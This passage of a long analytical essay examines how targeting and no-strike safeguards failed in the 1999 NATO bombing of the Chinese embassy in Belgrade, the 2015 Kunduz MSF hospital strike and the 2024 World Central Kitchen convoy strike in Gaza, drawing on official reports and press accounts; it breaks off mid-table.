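Hamre suggested, as one possible remedy, that target folders should describe how the analyst had located the target. He also wanted higher standards for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries. He promised specific recommendations later that summer.

The earliest measures mostly addressed problems other than the method used to locate the target. On 10 May, defense secretary William Cohen announced that the State Department would report when foreign embassies moved and that intelligence agencies would update no-strike databases faster. According to *Cohen*, he also promised stronger procedures for developing target information, including new ones for updating maps. These procedures could have covered the location method, but he did not mention it. TIME reported that an official had told the New York Times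 that the CIA quickly gave up any role in targeting.

In January 2000 Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent Congress the Pentagon's report on the lessons of the war. In the report's summary of the embassy bombing, Cohen and Shelton (2000) call the technique used to find the FDSP "severely flawed," but the specific corrections they list there are again faster updates to no-strike data and better reporting of embassy moves. They do not mention recording the method in the folder.

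The CIA focused on individual mistakes when it announced its punishments that April. Its investigators blamed an outdated map and faulty techniques, according to Swan. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded employees said the employees were scapegoats for a failure of the system. Hamre's testimony partly supports this argument, since he said officials were responsible for procedures that let an honest mistake go uncorrected. The analyst still chose a poor method, but the process gave reviewers no way to see that.

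By 2016 a rule close to Hamre's proposal was in force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on target development requires an analyst who derives new coordinates for a facility to record the method and sources with a code in the target database. Precise aim points should also come with a statement of their likely error. The instruction does not mention Hamre or the embassy, so the rule may have had a different origin.

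It also covers only part of what he wanted. A code can show that someone measured a building's position on a good pair of satellite images, but the mistake in Belgrade in 1999 was choosing the wrong building. An analyst could make the same mistake again, measure the embassy's position perfectly and still enter the correct code.

Other parts of the instruction offer more protection. The target folder must document its sources, and the intelligence agencies that vet it consider the target's function as well as its location. A reviewer who checked those sources might find a street address but nothing connecting it to the building in the photograph. This depends on the analyst recording the inference and the reviewer looking for it. The instruction's rules on recording a facility's location do not apply Hamre's stricter standard to office buildings, which they treat the same as refineries.

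## Why the no-strike search did not find the embassy

The first error was the wrong coordinates in the CIA's folder. The second was an outdated record that still placed the embassy in old Belgrade three years after it had moved. Because of that record, the no-strike search produced no warning.

### What the search returned

Senior intelligence officials described the search at the Department of Defense briefing on 10 May 1999. Staff ran the target's coordinates against several databases and studied images of the surrounding area. They found other facilities that the planners wanted to spare and concluded that a successful strike would not endanger them.

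Reviewers had some reason to trust this result. The officials said cross-checks had led staff to drop other targets during the campaign. They also said staff had many times moved an aim point or changed the method of attack to protect something nearby.

In the Department of Defense's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), Cohen said that NATO would have rejected the target if a map had shown the embassy in the right place. A correct entry would therefore have been enough to stop the strike, even if nobody had ever located the FDSP.

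One of the officials relied on the embassy's old address even after the attack. After hearing that bombs had hit the embassy, this official looked at the night's targets and assumed that the target nearest the embassy was the Ministry of Defence headquarters in old Belgrade. That was puzzling, because the map and the databases showed several other embassies closer to the ministry than the Chinese one.

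### Whose databases were out of date

Cohen initially blamed an outdated map. He told reporters that it dated from 1992, and that staff had updated it in 1997 and reviewed it again in 1998. The embassy had moved before the 1997 update, but staff missed the change both times.

The intelligence officials who spoke after him said that the importance of the map "can be overstated." They explained that a printed map is out of date within days, so staff rely on databases to check a target. This is the better explanation, because the no-strike search used the databases and could have caught the error whatever the map showed.

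Talk of an old map also caused needless confusion. Planners had not used only the 1992 map, and the 1997 edition showed the building. Salon's *Why the Chinese embassy was bombed* (1999) quotes Stratfor, a commercial website for military analysis, which called the old-map story "preposterous" and argued that such a map would have shown a vacant lot at the site, and that anyone looking at a satellite photograph would have noticed a large new building there.

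Tenet told his staff on 14 May, in a message the CIA (1999) later released, that the databases of the DIA, NIMA and the US European Command all lacked the embassy's correct location. Neither he nor the officials at the briefing named the individual systems. It is also unclear whether the three organisations had compiled their records independently or copied them from one another. If they had copied them, searching several databases would have been little better than searching one.

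### Three years without a report

A reporter at the briefing asked whether nobody had reported the embassy's move or a report had never reached the databases. The officials said it was too early to be sure, but that a search of stored messages had found no report. *Cohen*, the Pentagon's news story, quotes another official who thought the agencies might have received the information and failed to add it properly.

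When asked who was responsible for reporting an embassy's move, an official answered, "Anybody." Diplomats, civilian intelligence officers and the military could all have reported it, but no office was assigned to do so, and therefore nobody neglected a duty by not reporting it.

Many Americans knew that the embassy had moved. Salon reported that US officials, including the ambassador and the CIA's semi-public chief in Belgrade, had often attended events at the new building. One reporter suggested that the location was so obvious to people in the city that no one had thought to write it down. Officials replied that they did not know, though one conceded that the address was "knowable information" that had not reached them in a usable form.

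The officials also pointed to a staff shortage. The same people often worked on targets in both Iraq and Yugoslavia, and the intelligence agencies' budgets had been cut. One official agreed that more money would have kept the databases more current, but said this did not excuse the mistake. Tenet told his staff that the CIA would not hide behind "stretched resources or time pressures."

Tenet had raised the underlying problem in March 1999, two months before the bombing. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, a United Press International report (Hess, 2000), describes a secret strategy paper he issued that month, in which he wrote that the agencies needed accurate and current databases for continuous military operations, "not just post-warning surge." He meant that they should update the records continually instead of rushing to do so when a crisis began. In his annual report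 to Congress the following year, he called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current.

### The people nobody asked

Hamre told Congress that a few people in the US government knew where the embassy was, but that nobody had consulted them while developing the target. Hess writes that officers at several agencies knew the embassy's location.

A senior intelligence official told Salon that the people who identified the target had not been in Belgrade recently. None of the CIA officers who had recently worked in the city had reviewed the target list. Frank Anderson, a retired senior CIA official, thought this was likely. He guessed that a targeting team would assume its database already contained the basic facts, which would have been fine "if all their data was current." Another retired officer recalled that in his time the agency had sent people to photograph the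 Chinese embassy.

In the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), written two weeks after the strike, a group of analysts who followed the Kosovo campaign say they read an electronic discussion about targeting the FDSP but did not take part in it. They say they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake. Showing the proposal to more people would therefore have helped only if some of them knew the neighbourhood.

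On 10 May an official said that the CIA had not found the embassy's new location in its files, but the agency later found accurate maps there. The Independent's *Chinese Embassy Attack Was CIA Error* (1999) reports Tenet's testimony that military planners had not consulted these maps, and that the agency had others showing the embassy at its old address. A planner who asked for the CIA's maps might have received either kind, though seeing two that conflicted would at least have been a reason to call someone who had lived in Belgrade.

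### No reason to ask

At the briefing, a reporter pointed out that the United States had kept a mission in Belgrade until March 1999 and that its staff could have contacted the Chinese. An official replied that they could have, "if we had suspected that the Chinese embassy was near by."

This answer is circular. Staff would have asked for the embassy's address only if they had suspected it was close to the target. The database search was supposed to raise that suspicion, but it used the old address, so staff had no reason to ask. The photographs did not help either, because the building looked like it could be an administrative headquarters.

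Staff could have avoided this circular problem in at least two ways. They could have regularly confirmed the address of every embassy in Belgrade, whether or not anyone planned to bomb nearby. This would have been easy while American diplomats were still in the city. They could also have asked someone who knew Belgrade what stood at the target's coordinates, without mentioning embassies. According to one of the reporters, the building had Chinese flags outside and everyone in the city seemed to know what it was.

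The officials nearly accepted the second idea. One said that staff already routinely tried to show target lists to people who had been in the place, and agreed that this would become an "iron-clad requirement." They evidently had not done so for this target. When Salon asked the CIA the next day whether it would change the make-up of its targeting team, a spokesman declined to answer.

### Hamre's verdict

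In July 1999 Hamre told the House intelligence committee that the no-strike system was inadequate. He called the concept "fundamentally sound" but said it depended on databases that were not properly updated. He said that fifty years earlier, bombers could not tell embassies from legitimate targets, so the United States warned everyone and bombed anyway. He said it could no longer do that, so it needed databases accurate enough "to catch mistakes that will be made."

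He was right about the search itself, since staff compared the right things. But the fault went beyond a few old entries, because the databases depended on reports that no office had to send. Other entries would have gone out of date even if somebody had corrected the embassy's. Hamre partly acknowledged this when he criticised the process for developing and reviewing the databases. Cohen called the bombing an "institutional error" rather than a human or mechanical one.

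### The claim that the strike was deliberate

This explanation holds only if the embassy's entry was out of date. In October 1999 the London newspaper The Observer and the Danish daily Politiken reported that the entry was up to date and that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose.

FAIR describes their sources, all anonymous, as a flight controller in Naples, an intelligence officer who monitored Yugoslav radio from Macedonia, and a senior officer at NATO headquarters in Brussels. The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO* reports the intelligence officer as saying that Yugoslav military signals stopped for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Slobodan Milosevic's residence on 23 April, then resumed from the Chinese embassy compound. The Observer also reported that NATO removed the embassy from its list of forbidden targets after discovering these transmissions.

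According to Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the flight controller said that NATO's no-strike map showed the embassy at its correct address in New Belgrade.

Other details made the claim that the bombing was deliberate seem more plausible. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999), a New York Times report, quotes American officials and a Western diplomat who said the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers, although China described all three as journalists. This helps explain China's suspicion, but several 2,000-pound bombs could have destroyed such a centre without anyone aiming at it. NATO also never bombed the real FDSP headquarters, which seems odd if the target was as valuable as officials claimed.

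The French defence ministry concluded that the United States had run part of the campaign outside NATO's procedures, according to an article on the World Socialist Web Site (1999). This could have let American planners hide a target from their allies, but the FDSP proposal had passed through NATO headquarters, and France's chief of defence staff had heard of the target.

The British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, and a NATO official quickly denied the story. Cook said there was not "a single shred of evidence" for it and that the United States had searched its records exhaustively. In May, Cohen had said that a deliberate attack defied all logic, because the United States was trying to improve relations with China and he had been planning a visit there. Hamre testified that he had found no evidence of intentional wrongdoing. These statements rest mainly on a US review of its own records,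 so they cannot satisfy anyone who distrusts the reviewers.

The press investigations also had limits. Andrew Rosenthal, the New York Times's foreign editor, called the Observer article "not terribly well-sourced," according to the magazine In These Times. The Times's own inquiry found no evidence that the strike was deliberate, but FAIR noted that the inquiry identified none of its unnamed sources as European, whereas the Observer's were mostly European officers. William Arkin, who also concluded that the strike was an accident, had interviewed only American officers. FAIR reports that Holsoe, a Politiken reporter, insisted that NATO's defence and intelligence chiefs knew the truth.

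China's rejection of the American explanation relies instead on an argument from American competence. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted that the United States must have known where the embassy was, called the American account of how the analyst located the FDSP illogical, and found it inconceivable that every review had missed the error. This argument provides no direct evidence of an order to hit the embassy.

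It also assumes that American databases were in good order, which Tenet's strategy paper gives reason to doubt. The paper does not mention Belgrade, but Tenet wrote it before the bombing, so he could not have written it to excuse the strike. The paper and the House committee's examination of the original targeting documents make an accident considerably more likely than a deliberate attack, although the government that carried out the strike holds the decisive records.

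### What a correct entry would have meant

If NATO staff did remove the embassy from the list on purpose, outdated data does not explain why the search missed it. The embassy's entry would have been accurate until someone with authority deleted it, so faster updates would not have protected the building. The remedy would be strict control over who may delete an entry, with a permanent log of each deletion and the reason for it.

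The search result does not show whether the embassy's record gave an old address or someone had deleted it, because staff would have found no embassy near the target in either case. A dated history of changes to the record could show which happened, but neither Hamre in his testimony nor the officials in their briefing mentioned one.

The flight controller could also have been right about the map even if the strike was an accident. NATO officers in Naples may have had the correct address while the American databases that staff searched had the old one. This would be a failure to share data, and it would make the American account incomplete without making it dishonest. It would not explain why the map did not help when the CIA officer who had doubts contacted military officers in Naples.

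### Punishments and promised changes

The CIA announced its penalties in April 2000. Besides the one dismissal, they included warnings and letters of reprimand that barred staff from raises and promotions for a year, according to Swan.

Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) reports on a lawsuit by 15 current and former CIA staff. One of them, an officer with the pseudonym "Mitford," claimed that the agency had falsely blamed him and that his boss could have prevented the strike by checking with sources who knew Belgrade firsthand. The CIA declined to discuss his claim. Mitford had an interest in blaming his boss, but Hamre had already told Congress that planners failed to consult people who knew the address.

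The announced punishments were all at the CIA, which had misidentified the building, but the databases that Tenet listed belonged to the DIA, NIMA and the European Command. No particular person had been responsible for sending the missing report, so it would have been hard to discipline anyone for failing to send it.

China rejected the outcome on 10 April 2000 and again demanded punishment of those responsible, according to the Congressional Research Service. American officials considered the matter closed and believed the December 1999 agreement on property damage ruled out further Chinese demands for an explanation, an apology or punishment. In the same settlement, China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. The United States called its earlier payment to the victims and their families "voluntary" to avoid admitting legal liability.

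Within three days of the strike, Cohen promised that the State Department would report embassy moves and that the DIA and NIMA would update no-strike records faster. NATO kept bombing while this work began. The intelligence officials said staff could not review the whole country at once, so they would recheck the data around each new target as they chose it.

The DIA also planned to make information easier to share between agencies. Nextgov's *DIA tackles flow of intelligence* (1999) describes a system called JIVA, in which analysts would write documents from standard templates and label each piece of information so that others could reuse it. The DIA planned to equip the first five sites in the summer of 2000. According to the article, this kind of reuse was missing when the embassy was bombed. Such reuse could have helped if one agency had recorded the new address and the others had not,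 but not if nobody had recorded the move.

Of these measures, the State Department's new task dealt most directly with the gap in reporting, because it gave the job to a named organisation that already had people in most capitals. But it covered only embassies, and Cohen named no equivalent source for hospitals or schools that moved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later imposed a reporting duty for all protected sites, though it again leaves the job to whoever happens to notice.

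## Why the no-strike list did not reach the aircraft over Kunduz

No American office was responsible for reporting the Chinese embassy's location in Belgrade. In Kunduz, the people who ran the hospital reported its location themselves, and US staff recorded it correctly in the no-strike database. The coordinates passed through several headquarters in the days before the strike but never reached the gunship's crew.

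### What MSF sent and who received it

MSF had run the trauma centre since August 2011 and had shared its location before. On 29 September 2015, as fighting in the city worsened, it e-mailed the coordinates again to the US Department of Defense, the US Army in Kabul and the Afghan interior and defence ministries, according to MSF's initial internal review (2015). The e-mail gave separate coordinates for the main hospital building, which staff had measured directly in front of it, and the administrative office.

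Most of the recipients replied to MSF. The Department of Defense and the Army confirmed receipt and assured MSF that they had passed the coordinates to the appropriate parties. The Afghan interior ministry confirmed receipt orally. A United Nations intermediary said it had sent the coordinates to Resolute Support, the NATO mission that trained and advised Afghan forces.

The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016) reports that the UN forwarded copies to the deputy commander of NATO's mission in the north and to the Afghan general in charge of the army corps there. It also reports that MSF's liaison with the US government sent copies to Carter Malkasian, an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

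Guilhem Molinie, the head of MSF in Afghanistan, tried to reach Freedom's Sentinel, the separate American counterterrorism mission, but did not get through and assumed he had done enough. The missed contact probably made little difference, because General Campbell led both the American and the NATO forces and said that his headquarters had received the coordinates and distributed them to its subordinate headquarters.

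At least one operations centre had the hospital's coordinates on paper. The Washington Times (2016), which reviewed hundreds of pages of Central Command's investigative files, quotes an officer who remembered seeing them on a sheet at the start of a shift at least two days before the strike.

Accounts differ on whether the American troops in the city knew about the hospital. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training brief, states that the ground force did not know of an MSF facility in Kunduz. But The Intercept, citing the Associated Press, says a senior officer of the 3rd Special Forces Group wrote in his daily report on 2 October that the Taliban controlled the hospital and that he planned to clear its grounds. Both accounts could be true if the officer's information did not reach the team at the police compound.

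His report was also wrong about the Taliban. Malkasian had asked MSF whether the Taliban had overrun the hospital, and MSF had said no. That answer apparently did not reach the special forces, although the hospital's coordinates had gone to many of the headquarters above them.

### A plan without the list

American special forces wrote a plan for retaking Kunduz, called a concept of operations. They could have downloaded the no-strike list from several places and added it to the plan, according to The Washington Times, but nobody took the time. The investigators wrote that the list "was available but not considered."

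Staff then loaded the plan onto the gunship's computers. If the plan had included the no-strike list, the computers would have held the hospital's position before anything went wrong with the flight. The planners' omission was therefore more serious than the later ones, which happened during an emergency or after equipment had failed.

The planners were also in a hurry. One special forces soldier told investigators that the convoy had left for the city without clear guidance on its task, purpose or intended result. Campbell named the planning and approval process in Kunduz as one of the failures that contributed to the strike.

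The Afghan forces, who chose the night's targets, seem to have had no list either. Major Abdul Kabir, an Afghan officer who helped coordinate requests for air strikes, told The Intercept that nobody had briefed government forces on a no-strike list for the mission. A NATO official who worked on the joint inquiry with the Afghans said the earlier rules of engagement omitted the list and the new ones included it, but Kabir and others said they had noticed no difference.

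### The early take-off

The crew should have received the no-strike data at a briefing before the flight, but the gunship took off 69 minutes early because troops elsewhere had come under attack. The crew left without the normal briefing or the no-strike data because, Campbell said, such an emergency requires an immediate response. The troops turned out not to need the aircraft, and commanders sent it to Kunduz while it was in the air.

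According to the U.S. Department of Defense brief, the crew left with the ground force's radio frequency, its call sign and approximate coordinates. The Washington Times says the plan was also on the aircraft's computers. Neither account says the no-strike list was aboard.

The brief calls this kind of departure "not unusual" because staff normally sent the remaining information electronically during the flight. Taking off without the list was therefore an accepted risk, and the crew still had time to receive it. But now they would get it only if the data link worked or someone noticed that it had failed.

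### An e-mail nobody followed up

The satellite link carried text messages and video. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that its antenna began to fail almost immediately after take-off, while the Pentagon's brief says the link failed during refuelling. In both accounts, the failure came before the gunship reached Kunduz.

Someone e-mailed the no-strike list, including the hospital's location, to the aircraft, but the crew never received it. The sender never used another channel to ask whether it had arrived. The Washington Times attributes the e-mail to a ground commander but blames the operations centre for not following up, so it is unclear whose job that was.

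The broken link explains why the crew did not have the list, but not why nobody on the ground found out. An e-mail can leave the sender's computer normally even if the receiving equipment has failed. The sender therefore needs a reply confirming that the crew has the list and can open it. If no reply comes within a few minutes, the sender should assume that the message has failed and call the aircraft.

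The crew could still communicate by voice while the data link was down. They spoke to the ground controller by radio that night, and they sent their headquarters the target's coordinates just before firing, which they must have done by voice. The Washington Times concludes that the crew could have received the no-strike list the same way.

The crew needed only the protected sites near that night's targets. A list for the whole of Afghanistan, which might have had thousands of entries, would have been too long to read out, but reading out the hospital's name and coordinates would have taken less than a minute. The crew could have repeated the coordinates to catch mistakes.

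Headquarters and the crew both had reason to suspect a problem. The same failure stopped the gunship from sending video, so headquarters could have wondered whether e-mail was getting through. The crew knew they had missed their briefing and, according to the U.S. Department of Defense brief, could have asked for more information on the way.

Acknowledgements had worked better earlier in the chain, where MSF received several within days. But each covered only one step, so MSF could learn that an office had passed the coordinates on without learning whether an aircrew would ever see them. Ensuring that the crew had the current list would require the crew to confirm it and someone with authority over the mission to wait for that confirmation.

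Cox (2020) says in *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* that technical communications problems were not a significant factor in the targeting error. Cox, a former US Army lawyer who worked on training about the strike, attributes the error mainly to the ground force and the aircrew understanding the word "hostile" differently.

Cox may be right about why the crew thought they could fire. Campbell also described the loss of electronic communications as a contributing failure rather than the cause. But a no-strike list is supposed to stop an attack after people have made mistakes like these. Without the list, the crew had no record aboard that could show the building was a hospital. Even with it, they would have had to look up the building's position.

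### What the military changed

After the investigation, the military said it would load the coordinates of no-strike sites into aircraft systems before take-off, according to Government Executive. This is a good remedy for that night's failure, since a list already aboard does not depend on a satellite link. It works less well for a hospital that opens or moves after the data is loaded, because the crew would still need an update and the sender would need to know that it had arrived.

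General Votel of Central Command said the radio failure was not a systemic problem. He was talking about the antenna, which the Air Force had examined in detail. The unanswered e-mail was a procedural fault that could recur on an aircraft with a different antenna.

One discussion point in the Pentagon's training brief is who must make sure that everyone knows about the no-strike list. None of the brief's four lessons answers this, although one recommends that troops learn basic procedures that do not rely on technology. The official rules on distribution are little help, because they leave the last step to subordinate commanders.

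### How aid groups notify armed forces

MSF's e-mails were an example of humanitarian notification, in which aid groups tell the parties to a war where they are working. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)*, a guide for the charity's own staff, describes the usual procedure in three steps:

1. An aid group sends the coordinates and a description of a site or journey to the United Nations, usually to its humanitarian office, OCHA.
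2. OCHA passes them to an agreed contact in each armed force.
3. The armed force acknowledges receipt, "ideally."

Some notifications cover permanent sites such as hospitals and warehouses. Others cover journeys, and the guide recommends sending these 24 hours ahead so that military planners can use them. Such arrangements existed before the Kunduz strike. OCHA's *Deconfliction of Movements in Iraq* (2015) says that aid groups in Iraq and Syria could report fixed sites to the military coalition there from September 2014.

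An acknowledgement in the third step shows only that the agreed contact has the information. Staff still have to put it in a database or an order and get it to the people who fire. CNA's *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* proposes replacing improvised notification systems with a standard one, partly because armed forces could more easily enter consistent data into their own systems. This would reduce copying and conversion errors, but a crew could still take off without the information.

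Notification is voluntary and, like an entry on a no-strike list, does not change a site's legal protection. The Global Observatory's *Improving "Notification" Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019) stresses that a lack of notification does not excuse an unlawful attack. The attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians. The Pentagon's brief on Kunduz cites the related duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian or protected.

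A notification affects what is feasible in practice. An army that has never heard of a clinic may need aerial surveillance or local informants to find it. Once it has the clinic's coordinates, it can check a target against them in seconds, so it has much less excuse for not checking.

The Norwegian Refugee Council warns its staff against calling these records a "no-strike list," since soldiers might conclude that they may attack anything not on it. It also warns that aid groups are slower to remove old sites than to add new ones, partly because they fear that removing a site will put it in more danger. OCHA does not take responsibility for verifying the entries. When a long list is full of closed offices, officers have a reason to distrust its correct entries too.

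Warring parties have also hit sites they had been told about. The Global Observatory reports attacks on notified humanitarian and medical premises in Yemen, even though the head of OCHA had described the notification system there as largely effective. In Syria, attacks damaged or destroyed several facilities that were on the notification list or had UN support, and the UN set up a panel to review the system. Such attacks alone do not show whether the information got lost or the attacker ignored it, and better communications would help only if it got lost.

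### The aid convoy in Gaza

A strike in Gaza on 1 April 2024 shows in more detail how a notification can get lost inside an armed force. Israeli drones hit three vehicles of World Central Kitchen, a food charity, and killed seven people, including an Australian citizen. Australia appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response, and his findings are in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

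The charity had given Israel's liaison office its route, its vehicles, and the names and photographs of its staff. The office translated the approved details and sent them to Southern Command, the military headquarters responsible for Gaza. Southern Command's operations order for the food delivery mainly covered the jetty where the food came ashore. The convoy's movements were in a separate annex, which staff distributed several hours later.

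Neither the brigade that ordered the strike nor the drone operator received the details. Binskin could not establish whether staff had failed to send the annex on or to read all of it. Requiring the brigade to acknowledge receipt would have addressed only a failure to send the annex. To address a failure to read it, the brigade would have had to show that it knew the contents, for example by repeating the route and the description of the vehicles.

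Unlike the sender of the e-mail to the gunship, the brigade's staff did ask a question when they saw a gunman on one of the aid trucks. They contacted the liaison office, which could not reach the convoy but eventually got through to the charity's headquarters in the United States. Headquarters then exchanged WhatsApp messages with a worker in Gaza. The messages seem to have continued after the drones had hit the vehicles. Binskin thought a direct, real-time connection would probably have cleared up the confusion.

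The lost details were only part of the cause. Local guards had brought guns without the liaison office's approval, and the brigade took them for Hamas fighters. The division commander had forbidden further strikes around aid convoys that night, but brigade staff decided the situation had changed once the vehicles left the warehouse. They then attacked the second and third vehicles without identifying them again, which broke the military's rules. Officers this certain might have explained away the annex too, although they would have learned from it whose vehicles they were watching.

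Binskin had no power to compel witnesses, and he relied heavily on the military whose conduct he was assessing. He watched the full drone video, but without sound, so he could not use it to check what the brigade's staff had said to one another. Still, his account is more informative about the lost notification than the IDF's 5 April statement, *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), which blames mistaken identification and poor decisions and does not mention that the convoy's details had not reached the brigade.

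Israel later set up a joint cell where aid groups and Southern Command could coordinate. Binskin also recommended reliable real-time communications, markings visible by day and night, and sharing the vehicles' satellite positions with the military. Live positions would avoid the delay of sending a written annex down the chain, but only if the drone operator could see them. In August 2026 Israel closed its investigation into the killings (Chatelle, *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen*, 2026). Britain, Australia and Canada criticised the decision (The Irish Times, *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision*, 2026).

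## Why nobody matched the hospital's coordinates in time

The gunship reached Kunduz without the no-strike list, but its crew soon had the correct coordinates of the building they were meant to attack. They instead began watching the hospital at about 1:00 a.m., 68 minutes before they fired on it. In that time, US forces had the data for three comparisons, any one of which would have shown that the crew was targeting the wrong building.

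### How the crew came to watch the hospital

Garamone reports that someone fired a surface-to-air missile at the aircraft soon after it arrived. Campbell says only that the crew believed a missile had targeted them. The crew moved to an orbit about eight miles from the mission area, well beyond their usual distance.

There they received the coordinates of the former Afghan intelligence headquarters. The Afghan forces had supplied the right figures, and the American ground controller passed them on correctly. But when the crew entered them into the fire control system, the sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the headquarters. Campbell attributes this to the distance. A small error in a sensor's direction shifts the point it aims at more when the target is farther away. An error of 1.3 degrees moves that point sideways by about 300 metres at eight miles, compared with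 about 75 metres at two miles.

The crew could see that a field was not the target, so they asked for a description. The ground force commander, an American major in the police compound, asked an interpreter, who spoke to an Afghan soldier, who telephoned somebody else. Cox quotes the major as remembering the answer as "a long T-shaped building with a small off shoot." It stood in a walled compound with several outbuildings and an arched gate facing north. The crew searched around the field and found a large T-shaped building, which was the hospital.

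Margulies (2016) points out in *Centcom Report on the Kunduz Hospital Attack* that many buildings in the area had such a shape or gate. The crew repeatedly asked whether the target was a large T-shaped building, and the ground force said it was. Both agreed on the description without knowing they meant different buildings.

Published accounts put the two buildings 400 to 440 metres apart, but they are harder to reconcile on how close the hospital was to the field. Campbell says the hospital was the closest large building to the field, while Cox puts it about 400 metres south of the point where the sensors first settled. If both distances are right, the real target may have been nearer to the field than the hospital was.

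The Afghans may have described the hospital on purpose, but Cox considers this extremely unlikely. The coordinates support him, because anyone who wanted the Americans to destroy the hospital had no reason to give them the exact position of another building. *U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation* (2017), a note in a law journal, cites a New York Times Magazine article that raised the possibility because the description did not fit the intelligence headquarters' distinctive layout. Some Afghan troops did resent the hospital. *Special Report on Kunduz Province* (2015), by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) and the UN human rights office (OHCHR), says that soldiers insulted MSF staff leaving the city and accused them of helping the Taliban.

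### Two readings from the same coordinates

After the aircraft later returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates led the sensors to the intelligence headquarters. The Washington Times reported that the television sensor operator had re-entered them and was looking at the real target.

The crew had now got two different locations from the same coordinates. The first was wrong because they had been too far away, and they were now closer. They had found the hospital only by searching around that first location, so the second should have made them drop the hospital as a target. Instead, Campbell says, they stayed "fixated on the physical description." The sensor operator did not persuade the others, and they aimed the weapons at the hospital again.

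The aircrew's choice to rely on the description over the coordinates is easier to understand given that the coordinates had already failed once, while the description had led them to a building that seemed to fit. But the description had come through at least three people and roughly matched both buildings. The coordinates were the only information they had for telling the two apart.

### The coordinates nobody read back

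The ground force commander, a major, also had the correct coordinates of the headquarters. The crew could read the position of the building they were circling from their instruments and radio it to the ground controller. The Washington Times found that the major never asked them for it.

The two positions would have differed by about 400 metres. If the gap ran north to south, the latitudes would have differed by about 13 seconds, which is hard to miss when someone reads the figures aloud. A mismatch would have been good evidence that the crew had the wrong building only after the aircraft returned from eight miles out, because at that distance they already knew that their sensors did not match the coordinates.

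The major did not ask, because he thought everyone already understood. He told investigators that "there shouldn't have been any confusion" after he explained what he wanted. He could see neither building. Human Rights Watch's *Pentagon Hospital Attack Report Falls Short* (2016) puts him 9 km from the hospital, which seems too far for two places in the same city, but in every account he had no view of it. He also said he found it "unthinkable" that any essential service was still working in the west of the city after so much fire from there.

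The ground controller was on his first mission. He used nonstandard phrases, such as "soften the target," and confirmed the target without ever having seen the building. He told the crew that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine people they could see there were therefore hostile.

Cox blames the word "hostile" for the attack. In ordinary military speech, a "hostile" is an enemy. Under the rules of engagement, a "hostile act" allows troops to fire in self-defence, while a "declared hostile force" is one they may attack without waiting for it to do anything. The major wanted the aircraft to destroy heavy weapons and strongpoints that threatened the Afghan convoy. The controller seems to have used the word in its ordinary sense, but several of the crew thought he had declared everyone in the compound a hostile force, which he had no authority to do.

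This helps explain why the crew fired at people who showed no weapons, but not why they were aiming at the hospital. If they had understood the word correctly and the convoy had then come under fire, they might still have attacked the same building. Comparing coordinates would have prevented that too.

The crew had enough time to match the hospital's coordinates. Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)*, a legal commentary, quotes the investigators' finding, "This was not a time-sensitive target." The aircraft had recently refuelled, and the crew could see that nothing was threatening the convoy. Accounts of the convoy's position vary widely. Cox cites gun video that places it five kilometres from the hospital when firing began, but the sensor operator recalled that it had stopped about 650 metres from the objective.

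Some of the crew had doubts. The Washington Times reported that the fire control officer saw no threat from the buildings and talked of shooting only the people outside, but the controller insisted on destroying the compound. This disagreement was about how much to attack, and it did not lead anyone to ask whether they had the right place.

### One minute's warning

At about 2:07 a.m., the crew sent the building's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram, which could compare them with the no-strike list. That was the one check that would have identified the building as a hospital, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on the list.

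Campbell gives two reasons. Headquarters had no video or text messages from the aircraft because the data link had failed, and staff believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. Cox adds that the controller had justified the strike as self-defence, so it did not need approval from a higher headquarters. The crew therefore told Bagram what was about to happen without asking for permission, and did not wait for a reply.

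Campbell also reported that the command had no single system for vetting proposed targets against the no-strike list. The list was in a database, and the aircraft sent the target's coordinates separately. Someone had to think to compare the two, find the right entry and call the crew back within a minute.

The crew could have given Bagram much longer to check the coordinates. They watched the hospital for over an hour, and once they were back in their normal orbit they could have sent its coordinates and asked what was there. A rule requiring them to wait for an answer unless troops were actually under fire would have made the warning far more useful.

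The other two comparisons did not require a no-strike list. The crew would have learned from them that the building was not the target, which was reason enough not to fire, even without knowing it was a hospital.

### What the crew could see

The hospital's markings did not help the crew identify it. U.S. Central Command said the building had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, that an aircrew could readily see at night. MSF had put two of its own flags on the roof on 2 October and flew another at the entrance. MSF says the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light that night.

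Both accounts can be true. The crew relied heavily on an infrared sensor, which shows differences in heat, so a cloth flag on a roof might barely have shown up. The lights made the building easy to see but did not identify it as a hospital. A large red cross that infrared sensors could detect might have helped, but the law protects hospitals whether or not they display one.

The crew also saw no hostile activity or other evidence of a Taliban base. MSF's coordinator walked round the grounds from about 12:20 to 1:10 a.m. and found them calm, with the gate closed and unarmed guards on duty. The hospital had 105 patients, and surgeons were using the quiet night to catch up on operations.

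### Eighteen minutes after the first call

MSF's representative in Kabul made the first warning call to the NATO mission 11 minutes after the firing began. The aircraft kept firing for another 18 minutes.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:07 | The crew send the hospital's coordinates to Bagram | Campbell |
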